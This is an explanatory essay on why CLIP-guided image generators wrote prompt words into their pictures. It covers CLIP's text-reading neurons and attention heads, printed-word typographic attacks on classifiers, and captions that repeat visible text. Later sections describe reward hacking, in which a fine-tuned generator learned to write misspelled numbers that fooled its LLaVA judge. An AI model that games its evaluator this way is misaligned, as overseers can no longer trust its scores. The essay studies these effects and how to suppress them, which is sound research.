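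Any one written word should be less useful when the prompt is long. Writing "car" in the desert picture would match only part of the description, and letters would do little to make the scene look dramatic. Writing out the whole prompt would match more of it, but the picture hardly has room for that many legible words. This is inferred from how the loss works, since nobody seems to have varied the length of the prompt and counted the letters.

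Longer prompts still sometimes produced lettering. CLIPDraw wrote "Yeti" for a four-word prompt, and the later CLIPAG system attempted "fiesta" for a caption about dancing, music and costumes. In both cases, as with "CLIPDRAW", the optimizer wrote a distinctive noun and left out the rest. One such word may account for much of CLIP's encoding of a sentence, in which case writing it would raise the CLIP score more than writing "taking" or "with".

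The blogger nostalgebraist built an image generator for a Tumblr bot that could write text in its pictures. In *frank’s image generation model, explained*, written after GLIDE's release, nostalgebraist says that DALL-E, VQGAN+CLIP and GLIDE may write text "on occasion, but only in a very limited way".

The remark is compatible with a hit rate of at least 29% because nostalgebraist was applying a much higher standard. The bot needed pictures containing whatever text it specified, sometimes several lines of it. A picture of peas with a wobbly "peas" in it is very limited writing by that standard, but it would be a hit in Materzyńska and colleagues' count if the word was large enough. The remark also covers two generators that don't depend on CLIP's gradient, so it isn't an estimate for VQGAN+CLIP in particular.

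Before building the new generator, nostalgebraist had tried CLIP guidance with a specially trained image generator and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on images with text. It didn't really work. The blogger gives several reasons to expect this:

- CLIP can read a little, but not well enough to recognize arbitrary text.
- It sees images at a low resolution, which can make small letters illegible.
- Most cutouts don't contain the full text, so it isn't clear that CLIP should score them as a match.

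All three problems are worse for a sentence than for a short word, which can be large enough to be legible at low resolution and still fit inside most cutouts. This could help explain why the published examples contain isolated words and fragments, and why whole prompts are hard to find.

The main text of Crowson and colleagues' paper doesn't mention written words, though it discusses other defects, such as clutter and unwanted textures. This omission is weak evidence that lettering was uncommon with descriptive prompts. By then people had been using the method publicly for about a year, and the team had watched them do it, so the team would probably have mentioned obvious lettering if it had appeared in most pictures from ordinary prompts. But the paper's purpose was to present the method and its results rather than list its faults, and the team may have seen letters as part of the style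 or thought them too minor to mention.

The evidence indicates that single-word prompts put their words into the pictures fairly often, at least when many of the prompts were nonsense. The rate was probably lower for the longer descriptions that most people used, but nobody has published a number. Researchers could estimate it by running EasyOCR on a large set of saved pictures and prompts from 2021, and also scoring each picture against someone else's prompt to measure chance matches.

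## How CLIP's image encoder reads

A written word can raise CLIP's score only if the image encoder turns the visible letters into information in the embedding and that information brings the embedding closer to the prompt's. If the encoder detected lettering but not which letters it contained, writing "taxi" in a picture would raise the score for the prompt "a yeti" as much as writing "yeti" would. The parts of the encoder that turn letters into this information are its reading pathway.

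### Neurons for a thing and its name

Goh and colleagues found the first direct evidence from inside the network by examining its neurons, units that each produce a number, called an activation, in response to an image. They concentrated on a mid-sized CLIP model called RN50-x4 and mostly examined the last layer of neurons before the network condenses their activations into the embedding.

To learn what a neuron in CLIP's image encoder responds to, researchers recorded which images activated it most, and did the same with pictures of English words. They also used feature visualization, a method similar to DeepDream that adjusts an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible.

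One neuron responded to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to drawings of Spider-Man and to pictures of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The team called these multimodal neurons. It judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from this layer to be interpretable, but some of those have nothing to do with text.

These neurons matter for guided synthesis because of how they feed into the score. If we ignore where things are in the picture, Goh and colleagues' approximation of the score is

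$$\text{score}\approx\frac{x^{\top}W\,t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

where $x$ lists the activations of the neurons, $t$ is the prompt's embedding and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given prompt, $Wt$ is a list of weights, one for each neuron. If the Spider-Man neuron has a large positive weight for the prompt "Spider-Man", activating it raises the score by the same amount whether a masked figure or the written name did the activating. The team calls the approximation "somewhat extreme", but they checked its predictions for words describing emotions. When they artificially raised the activation of the most important neuron for an emotion on a blank image, the match with that emotion's name improved.

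"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" measured how well written words could change CLIP's classifications. The researchers placed text at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the results with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses CLIP's features. They counted an attack as successful if the intended class became the most likely one. Without the added text, the probe classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

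| Intended class | Printed text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 7.0% | 36.4% |

These success rates don't represent typical words, because the team found three of the texts by looking for neurons sensitive to particular writing, and "shark" by searching the class names for short ones that worked well. Matching letters can't explain the results, since "trash" doesn't look like "waste container", nor "meow" like "Siamese cat". The printed text must have activated features that the probe associates with photographs of the class. For "trash", this could partly be because bins often have the word on them, but that explanation is less likely for "meow".

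CLIP may still represent the pictured object even when an attack succeeds. The probe ranks a fixed list of classes, and an image that contains both a cat and the word "trash" can match two of them.

### Spelling as well as meaning

Some neurons in the same layer respond to how a word is spelled. One detects strings ending in "-ing", and its activation depends roughly on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another. The neuron responds to text in different font sizes and to rotated text. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help CLIP represent text it can't fully read.

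They also compared the activations for pictures of different words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 words to remove what all pictures of black text on white have in common. The nearest neighbours of "xbox" included "Nintendo", "Playstation" and "Console", which are related in meaning, but also "Box" and "Lightbox", which are spelled similarly. For "France" they included "Paris" and "Francis". The activations evidently reflect both meaning and spelling.

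Materzyńska and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. To test for meaning, they used only the image encoder from the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. They rendered category names as pictures, such as the word "playground" on a white background, and matched each photograph to the word picture with the most similar image embedding. CLIP never trained on this task, since its training compares images only with captions.

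The correct word came first for 15.58% of photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories, and for 10.58% of those from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. These rates are about 57 and 106 times those expected from guessing, which are about 0.27% and 0.1%. The paper's table has these two baselines the other way round, apparently by mistake. CLIP did much better, with 37.25% and 56.72%, when it compared the photographs with category names encoded by the text encoder, as is usual.

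In some of the matches, the encoder may only be recognizing the same written word rather than its meaning, because a photograph of a bakery can have "bakery" over the door. Materzyńska and colleagues don't report removing such photographs, so the figures may overstate how closely CLIP connects a written word with the appearance of what it names.

The spelling test used random strings of three to eight letters, each rendered as a picture. CLIP had to pick the matching string from 20,000 candidates, this time using its text encoder. It picked correctly for 61.77% of the nonsense strings and 76.38% of real words. When it matched strings to pictures instead, the rates were 79.19% and 91.46%. Guessing would succeed once in 20,000 attempts.

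CLIP almost certainly never saw most of these nonsense strings in training. It can pick the right one only if both encoders retain much information about individual letters and their order. The optimizer needs the same information to write nonsense prompts into pictures, which VQGAN+CLIP did more often than it wrote real words. The higher retrieval rates for real words could come from their meaning or from CLIP having seen them before.

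### Do words and pictures share a representation?

Lemesle, Sawayama and Valle-Perez (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, studied the question using an experiment that psychologists run on people. A word printed over a picture interferes with how people recognize the picture, by an amount that depends on how the two are related in meaning. If CLIP represented words and objects in the same way, its classifications might show the same effect.

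Words in a picture distorted CLIP's classifications, for both broad and narrow categories, but the size of the effect did not depend on how the word related to the picture. Lemesle and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image encoder does not use a shared representation for word meanings and images.

This seems to conflict with the existence of a neuron that responds to both Spider-Man and the word "spider", but such neurons may carry only part of the information about a word. Goh and colleagues looked for striking neurons and displayed them, which doesn't show how much CLIP relies on them to read. Materzyńska and colleagues see Lemesle's result as consistent with their own because CLIP handles nonsense strings well.

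A little geometry shows why the disagreement matters less for written prompt words than for theories about CLIP. Let $u$ be the embedding of a photograph of a playground, $w$ the embedding of a picture of the word, and $t$ the embedding of the caption "playground", all of length 1. Then

$$u\cdot w=(u\cdot t)(w\cdot t)+u_{\perp}\cdot w_{\perp}$$

where $u_{\perp}$ and $w_{\perp}$ are the parts of the two image embeddings at right angles to the caption. Training pulls both images toward the caption, but nothing in the training directly pulls them toward each other. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the caption, their shared link to it contributes only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to their similarity with each other. The rest depends on whatever else they have in common, which may be very little. This could be why matching words to photographs worked far better than chance but fairly badly overall.

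CLIP-guided synthesis compares the picture with the prompt's embedding, so a written word can score the full 0.3 without otherwise resembling a photograph of the thing. Lemesle's result also fits the earlier account of the optimizer, in which the gains from a better yeti and from the word "yeti" roughly add up. If a word's effect doesn't depend much on the rest of the picture, writing it should help in a good picture as well as a bad one.

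### Captions that repeat the writing

Materzyńska and colleagues suggested that CLIP learned to confuse words with things because the two appear together in web images. Lin, He and colleagues looked for a more specific cause in captions that repeat words visible in the image (*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, 2023). They ran a text-recognition program on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images widely used to train later CLIP models.

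The program found text in 54.6% of the images. In a third of all the images, at least one visible word also appeared in the caption. Across all captions, 15.4% of the words exactly matched a word found in the corresponding image, or 30.5% if slight misreadings were allowed.

LAION-2B is a biased sample of the web because its creators used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs with a similarity below 0.28. If CLIP gives higher scores to images that contain words from their captions, this filter would keep more of those pairs. Lin and colleagues therefore also examined Conceptual 12M, which was built with hand-written rules and without CLIP. The program found text in 37.1% of its images, and 6.2% of caption words were visible in the images, or 16.8% with the allowance for misreadings. Images repeat caption words less often in Conceptual 12M than in LAION-2B, but the repetition is still far from rare.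 Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same count for the 400 million images used to train the original CLIP.

To measure how much the repeated words contribute to the score, Lin and colleagues erased them and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. As a control, they did the same to areas positioned where other images had text. They scored all the images with OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

| Images from LAION-2B | Mean similarity to caption |
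|---|---|
| With text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| With text, random areas erased | 0.334 |
| With text, words shared with the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Without any text | 0.322 |

Erasing the shared words lowered the mean score by 0.035 more than erasing random areas did. The images then scored below those that never had text. The filter may explain this, since a picture that fits its caption poorly could still pass the 0.28 threshold if it contained the caption's words.

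Large text did not usually score higher than small text, and even small text could dominate the score, which may help explain why generators drew a few letters in a corner. When the team rendered pairs of words on a blank background, the scores declined gradually for very long pairs. They take this as a sign that CLIP recognizes text word by word. That would fit the isolated words in the published examples, though resolution could also be a factor.

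### Training CLIP on images without text

The repeated words gave CLIP an opportunity to learn to read from captions. Lin and colleagues also trained CLIP models from scratch on different subsets of LAION-2B, with the same procedure each time. With 12 million image-caption pairs, a ViT-B model trained on a random subset classified 31.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 37.0% for one trained only on images without text and 12.9% for one trained only on images with text.

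To separate the effect of text in images from the effect of captions that repeat it, they then trained models with a ResNet, a convolutional image encoder, on three million pairs in which every image contained text. When no caption shared a word with its image, the model classified 19.3% of ImageNet correctly, close to the 20.4% from a random selection. When every word of every caption was visible in its image, the model classified only 1.2% correctly.

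So the harm came mainly from captions that repeated the writing in their images, presumably because a model can then match an image with its caption by reading, with little need to learn what things look like. Ordinary web data includes pairs with and without this repetition, and CLIP learned from it both to read and to recognize things by their appearance.

Finally, the team trained a larger model on about 107 million pairs after removing every image in which the program had detected text. They tested how well it could read by making pictures of common words and measuring how closely the model matched each picture to its word.

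| Model | Training pairs | Mean similarity to rendered words | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' text-free model | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% |
| CLIP trained on unfiltered web data | 128 million | 0.268 | 17.6% |

The last row is the best check on whether the text-free model read poorly just because it had less data. The model in that row had only slightly more data, yet its similarity score for rendered words was much higher. CLIP models often give unrelated images and captions a similarity well above zero, so the text-free model's 0.163 doesn't mean that it kept half the reading ability. It may well have kept some, though, since the program that removed images with text must have missed a few.

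This is close to the experiment needed to test Materzyńska and colleagues' hypothesis, and the result supports it. CLIP's tendency to reward written words depends heavily on its training data and is not an inevitable result of comparing images with captions. Lin and colleagues didn't use their text-free model to guide an image generator, but they released it, so anyone could run the same prompts with both models and see whether the letters disappear.

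### The attention heads that carry text

Later research has looked for the reading pathway in CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer, or ViT. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and represents each one with a list of numbers. An extra list, called the CLS token, gathers information from the patches layer by layer and eventually becomes the embedding. This happens through attention heads, each of which gives every patch a weight and adds a weighted mixture of the patches' information to the CLS token. ViT-B, the smallest model in this research, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

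For *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class on images from 100 ImageNet categories. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the CLS token, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the end in all five models tested.

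To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with little text and added words along the bottom. They gave each head $h$ a score for how much of its attention to the patches went to the words:

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}A_{h,j}(x)}{\sum_{j}A_{h,j}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,j}(x)$ is the head's weight on patch $j$ of image $x$. Most heads in ViT-B had unremarkable scores, but a few, all in the second half of the network, had very high ones. The word probe's accuracy began to climb just after those heads.

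The highest-scoring head also attended more to the patches when an image contained text. When there was no text, it attended more to the CLS token itself, which adds nothing from the picture. On the original ImageNet photographs, its attention to the patches fell into two groups, and the higher group included photographs with watermarks and copyright tags that the experimenters had not added.

Attention to text doesn't prove that a head passes the text on, so the team intervened. They forced the chosen heads to direct a fixed share of their attention to the CLS token. The larger this share, the less the printed word affected the classification. They then switched off the heads' contributions to the CLS token entirely and compared the result with simply detecting the text and blurring it:

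| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy with wrong words, original model | Heads switched off, same images | Text blurred, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Accuracy on images without added text fell by less than one percentage point in every model except ViT-B, where it rose slightly. Accuracy on the blurred images gives a rough estimate of how much could be recovered. By that measure, switching off the heads recovered about 92% of the lost accuracy in ViT-B but only 67% in ViT-G, so these heads account for most of the words' effect but not all of it.

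A separate test of word recognition supports the same conclusion. Given a photograph of a word and a short list of options, the original ViT-B picked the right one about 55% of the time, and the version without the eight heads was still right 25% of the time. In ViT-H the loss was only 12 points. Some reading must therefore go through other heads. The patches also keep their information about the text, since the intervention only blocks its route to the CLS token, but CLIP's score depends on that route.

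The exact heads may differ in the CLIP models that guided image generators in 2021. Hufe and colleagues used OpenCLIP models, an open reproduction of CLIP, and Lin's results suggest that the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B responds to text more strongly than OpenAI's. The neurons Goh described come from a ResNet, which has no such heads in its earlier layers. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) supports the basic finding with a different method. It identifies "lexical heads" in five CLIP variants and shifts their attention away from patches with text. This improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary images.

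A head that carries text may also do other things. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) studied four later vision-language models, which produce text about images, and found that heads responsible for reading could also be used to describe the content of image regions without text. The result doesn't show that CLIP's heads do the same, since CLIP is a different model.

### Where the text ends up in the embedding

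CLIP's image encoder mixes information about text and objects in its embeddings. In *CLIP in Mirror*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) partly separated the two by flipping images horizontally, which garbles text but leaves objects recognizable. Across ten collections of images, the average cosine similarity between an image's embedding and that of its mirror image was 0.985. After they added words to the images, it fell to 0.823.

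Wang and colleagues then looked at the individual numbers in the embedding. Flipping an image changed the sign of about 7% of them when the image had no added text, and about 24% when it did. They treat the numbers that change sign as the most affected by text. But any number may depend on both text and objects, so their method also uses the differences between the original and flipped embeddings in the remaining positions. With the resulting text features, CLIP identified the added word 73.95% of the time, up from 39.32% with the ordinary embedding.

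Materzyńska and colleagues also used learned linear projections to separate information about written words from information about visual content. Together with the work on attention heads, this suggests that fairly few heads add the information about written words to the embedding, where it is more spread out across dimensions.

The mirror experiments support the earlier suggestion that a written word raises the CLIP score less when a cutout is flipped horizontally. But if the program flips each cutout with a probability of one half, about half of them still show the word the right way round, which may be enough to keep it in the picture.

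### What generated pictures add

Classification tests measure the effect of a complete word. An optimizer that starts from noise has no word at first, and it can produce one only if small changes toward letters already raise the score. If CLIP responded only to finished words, the score would stay flat while the first strokes formed, and the gradient would not guide the optimizer toward letters. The letters in generated pictures show that an optimizer can get from noise to writing, at least from some starting points.

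The "-ing" neuron suggests how part of this route might work. It responds more strongly the closer a string is to its target, so a misspelled attempt can still partly activate it. But changing a whole letter is a large step for an optimizer that adjusts strokes or pixels slightly, so CLIP must also respond to half-formed letters. Goh and colleagues did not measure that response, but they did find an example of it. One of the first feature visualizations of a neuron for South Africa contained the text "Imbewu", which they then learned was the name of a South African television drama. The optimizer adjusted the image only to activate that one neuron, and no prompt contained the word.

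Generated pictures are much weaker evidence of where in the encoder the reading happens, because backpropagation combines the effects of every layer into one gradient for the image. An encoder with eight specialized reading heads and one with the same ability spread over all its heads could both lead a generator to write "yeti" in the corner of a picture.

It would help to combine the two kinds of experiment by running VQGAN+CLIP on the same prompts and random starts with Hufe's text heads switched on and then off. If the yeti remained and the letters vanished, those heads would be responsible for the written words too. The experiment would also be a demanding test of the intervention. Hufe and colleagues say they couldn't try attacks optimized against their modified models because typographic attacks aren't differentiable. That is true of printing a chosen word on a photograph, but CLIP-guided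 synthesis can produce letters by following a gradient. If writing still raises the CLIP score through some other route in the modified encoder, several hundred steps of optimization might well find it.

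## Diffusion models steered by a judge that can read

CLIP-guided diffusion still used CLIP as the judge, the model that scores how well a picture fits the prompt. CLIP could still recognize written words, so putting the prompt's words in the picture should still have raised the score. But the generator was different, and it limited the pictures the program could produce in a different way. The text-conditioned generators of 2022 then worked without a judge.

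### How CLIP steers the denoising

The public notebooks typically used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which has no captions. In training, each noisy image is a mixture of a clean image $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when the image is almost clean and close to 0 when it is almost pure noise. The network's estimate of the noise is $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$, and solving the equation for the clean image gives a prediction of the finished picture:

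$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Each denoising step then has four parts:

1. The diffusion model estimates the noise. This gives the prediction $\hat x_0$, and also a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a variance $\Sigma_\theta$ for the next, slightly less noisy image.
2. The program takes cutouts of $\hat x_0$, and CLIP compares each one with the prompt.
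3. Backpropagation computes how changing each pixel of the noisy image $x_t$ would change the average loss.
4. The program shifts the mean in the direction that lowers the loss and draws the next image from around the shifted mean.

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, give the update for a CLIP score computed directly from the noisy image. With the notebooks' loss in its place, the update becomes

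$$\hat\mu=\mu_\theta(x_t)-s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d(u_k,v)$$

Here $u_k$ is the embedding of the $k$-th cutout, $v$ is the prompt's embedding and $d$ is the same spherical distance as in VQGAN+CLIP. The variance is small near the end of a run, so a gradient of the same size moves the picture less than it does earlier.

The guidance scale $s$ controls how strongly CLIP steers the picture. At zero, the prompt has no effect on the ImageNet model's output. Raising the scale makes the pictures match the prompt better, but also makes them less varied and less like the images the diffusion model learned to make.

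The right value depends on the program. Replicate's *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, the page for a public tool based on Crowson's code, gives a default of 1,000, with 16 cutouts and 1,000 denoising steps. It recommends starting from about 5 for the smallest model, which makes 64×64-pixel pictures, and warns that some prompts need other values. The tool also adds loss terms that smooth the picture and keep its colours within the valid range.

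### Why CLIP scores noisy images badly

CLIP learned from ordinary web images, but $x_t$ is pure noise at the start of a run and still looks like a photograph behind heavy static halfway through. CLIP's score for such an image and the gradient of that score therefore mean little.

The notebooks dealt with this by scoring the predicted clean image. This only partly solved the problem, because early predictions are blurry. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, and the network's best single estimate is roughly their average. CLIP had little training on blurry averages either. Small letters can't show up in them, so they probably have to form in the later steps, when CLIP has less influence because of the variance.

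Scoring the prediction is also slow, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model at every step. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later technique of this type, universal guidance, took almost two minutes per picture on an A100 graphics card, compared with four seconds for ordinary sampling.

GLIDE's developers instead trained new CLIP models on noisy images. The image encoder receives the noisy image and the step number $t$, and the training is otherwise the same as for the original CLIP. This follows classifier guidance, an older technique that steers a diffusion model toward a category such as "goldfish". *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains that the classifier in that technique also has to train on noisy images.

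Nichol and colleagues compared pictures guided by a noise-aware CLIP with those from a popular CLIP-guided notebook. They judged the noise-aware CLIP's pictures to be of equal or higher quality, even though it needed no augmentation or extra loss terms. The comparison didn't address lettering, and it wasn't clean, because the two systems used different ImageNet diffusion models and only the noise-aware one enlarged its pictures with GLIDE's upsampler.

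### Did diffusion produce fewer words than VQGAN?

The mathematics gives a reason to expect fewer stray words. When the notebooks score $\hat x_0$, the gradient for the noisy image is CLIP's gradient for the prediction multiplied by the derivative of the prediction. For an ideal denoiser, a standard result gives this derivative as

$$\frac{\partial\hat x_0}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)$$

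The covariance describes how the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ differ from one another. If some of those images have letters on a shop front and others don't, CLIP's gradient can push the picture toward letters there. But if none of them has letters in the sky, the covariance in that direction is close to zero, so the gradient has almost no effect there, even if letters would raise CLIP's score a lot. Letters should therefore mostly appear where a photograph could plausibly have them.

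Real denoisers aren't ideal, and a high guidance scale can push a picture well outside what the diffusion model learned. VQGAN has no step like denoising, which repeatedly pulls the whole picture back toward the training images. Its decoder limits what each patch can look like, but the optimizer can arrange the patches freely. The training images probably don't explain any difference between the two, because the default VQGAN also learned from ImageNet.

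Nobody seems to have published a count of how often CLIP-guided diffusion or Disco Diffusion wrote prompt words into images, or a comparison with VQGAN+CLIP on the same prompts. It is therefore unclear whether the rates differed, or by how much. Clear documented examples are also hard to find. Some users did adopt notebook settings meant to suppress text, which suggests that letters appeared often enough to annoy them.

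### Guidance without a judge

Classifier-free guidance steers a text-conditioned diffusion model with its own knowledge of captions. During training, the program replaces some of the captions with empty ones. GLIDE's developers did this for 20% of captions in a final round of training. The same network can then estimate the noise either with the prompt $c$ or without it ($\varnothing$), and the program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

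$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

At $s=1$ this is the estimate with the prompt. At $s=3$ the program moves three times as far from the promptless estimate. This method requires a second estimate at each step.

Nichol and colleagues compared the two kinds of guidance on captions from MS-COCO. They added both to GLIDE's full-sized text-conditioned model, so even with CLIP guidance the generator already had the caption. People saw two pictures at a time and chose the more photorealistic one or the one that fitted the caption better. The results are Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

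| Guidance | Photorealism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP, scale 2 | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free, scale 3 | 82.7 | 110.9 |

By the Elo formula, people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for photorealism and 62% of the time for fit with the caption, if ties count as half a win. They would still prefer CLIP guidance to no guidance about 69% of the time for fit with the caption.

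As Nichol and colleagues turned up the two guidance scales, however, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. They suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the scores, and ran the human comparison to check. The result supports them in that the CLIP score clearly overstated how well the pictures fitted their captions.

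It doesn't show what in the pictures raised the score. Written words are a possible cause, particularly since one CLIP guided the pictures and a different one scored them, and letters should raise the score from either. But the paper reports no lettering, and there was probably little, because MS-COCO captions describe whole scenes and the noise-aware CLIP works on pictures only 64 pixels square. At that size, a four-letter word with letters six pixels wide would span more than a third of the picture.

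### Why letters stop paying off

With classifier-free guidance, no model scores the picture during generation. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt, but not its image encoder, which is the part that can recognize words in a picture. The diffusion network only estimates what a noisy picture with this caption probably looked like when it was clean. If few pictures captioned "yeti taking a selfie" have "yeti" written in a corner, the pictures it generates from that prompt rarely will either.

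The pull toward letters doesn't vanish completely, because some training pictures do contain words from their captions, and guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures with the caption from pictures in general. Nichol and colleagues describe this as an implicit classifier. Roughly speaking, guidance favors pictures in proportion to

$$p(x\mid c)\left[\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^{s-1}\propto\;p(x\mid c)\;p(c\mid x)^{s-1}$$

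The factor $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that a picture $x$ has the caption $c$. Suppose that 2% of the training pictures with a yeti caption contain the written word "yeti", and that a picture of a yeti has a yeti caption with probability 0.5 if it contains no writing and 0.9 if it contains the word. At $s=3$ the odds of getting the word rise by a factor of $(0.9/0.5)^2=3.24$, so the share of pictures with the word rises from 2% to about 6%.

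These numbers are invented, and the formula is only an approximation because the program applies guidance separately at each noisy step. But they show the difference from VQGAN+CLIP. The network starts from how often words appear in real pictures, and a probability can't go above 1, so adding the word to a picture that already clearly shows a yeti can raise the probability only a little. VQGAN+CLIP's default loss keeps falling as long as anything, including another letter, brings the picture closer to the prompt.

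Some people later added CLIP guidance back. Hugging Face's notebook *CLIP Guided Stable Diffusion using diffusers* has separate scales for classifier-free guidance (7.5 by default) and CLIP guidance (100). Its default CLIP model was trained on LAION-2B, and Lin and colleagues found that such a model responds more strongly to written words than OpenAI's does. Anyone could use this notebook to test the explanation by keeping the prompt and random seed fixed, raising the CLIP scale from zero, and counting the letters in the images.

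CLIP can also judge finished pictures. In the GLIDE paper's comparison with the original DALL-E, CLIP chose the best of 256 DALL-E pictures for a prompt. This selection could favor a picture with the prompt's words in it, but only if DALL-E had already produced one, because selection can't turn stray marks into letters.

### Generators that can spell

Early text-conditioned diffusion models could rarely write legible words, even when a prompt asked for them. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues attribute the improvement in newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX to better text encoders, including ones based on large language models. They worry that these newer models will also write insults and slurs.

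Legible writing in a current generator's picture is therefore usually there because the prompt asked for it. But if a judge that could read steered such a generator, it would presumably write the prompt into the picture more easily than VQGAN did, because it can already produce letters, whereas the optimizer in 2021 had to build them out of patches or strokes.

### What happened when a judge came back

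Developers bring judges back in reward fine-tuning. The generator makes pictures, a judge gives each one a score called a reward, and a program adjusts the generator's weights so that high-scoring pictures become more likely. Unlike CLIP-guided synthesis, which changes one picture at a time, fine-tuning changes the generator itself, so a trick it learns can turn up in every later picture. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the reward by exploiting a flaw in the judge without improving the results.

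Black and colleagues developed a method of this kind called DDPO and applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. It treats each denoising step as a decision and estimates the gradient of the expected reward as

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right]$$

Here $r(x_0,c)$ is the reward for the finished picture. In practice the program first subtracts the average reward for the prompt, so the steps that led to above-average pictures become more likely and the others less likely. The method needs no gradient from the judge, so letters can't grow pixel by pixel along CLIP's gradient, as they could in 2021. Training reinforces letters only if the generator first produces something letter-like by chance and the judge scores it higher than the other pictures for the same prompt.

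For rewards based on the prompt, the judge was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images in text. LLaVA described the picture, and the program compared the description with the prompt using a measure called BERTScore recall. With embeddings of length 1 for the prompt's tokens $a_i$ and the description's tokens $b_j$, it is

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\;a_i\cdot b_j$$

Each of the $n$ prompt tokens is scored by its best match anywhere in the description, and extra words in the description do not lower the score.

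When the team trained the generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, it began to put words in the pictures. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" above a group of eight turtles. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack on LLaVA, which took the text as evidence of the right number. The picture might have earned credit even without that mistake, because a description of turtles with the word "six" written above them would still have contained "six", which counts toward the recall score.

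This fits the explanation from 2021 well. The reward depended on the prompt, the judge could read, and the right number of turtles was hard to draw. VQGAN+CLIP likewise produced text more often when its prompt was a nonsense string with nothing to draw. The misspelling also makes sense, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 couldn't spell and the text only had to be good enough for LLaVA to accept.

The results for the paper's other rewards also fit this explanation. Rewarding beauty moved the generator toward artistic drawings, and rewarding pictures that were hard to compress eventually made it produce noise. Neither reward depended on the prompt, so writing the prompt in the picture would not have raised either one.

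The evidence is thin, because the paper describes only one picture with writing and doesn't report how often writing appeared. Another experiment also used LLaVA, with prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The published pictures became more faithful and more cartoon-like, and the paper doesn't mention letters in them. But the team picked the last version of each model before its pictures began to deteriorate, so these examples wouldn't show lettering that appeared later in training. LLaVA also isn't fully independent of CLIP. Its image encoder is a CLIP model, so CLIP's training may be why LLaVA readily accepts a written word.

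### Newer judges and unrequested text

Reward hacking causes other flaws besides written words. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a generator that builds images piece by piece instead of denoising them. As the reward, they tried a human-preference model based on CLIP, an object detector, a language model that checks pictures against prompts, and a combination of the first two. Under every reward, they found distorted structures, such as misshapen tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

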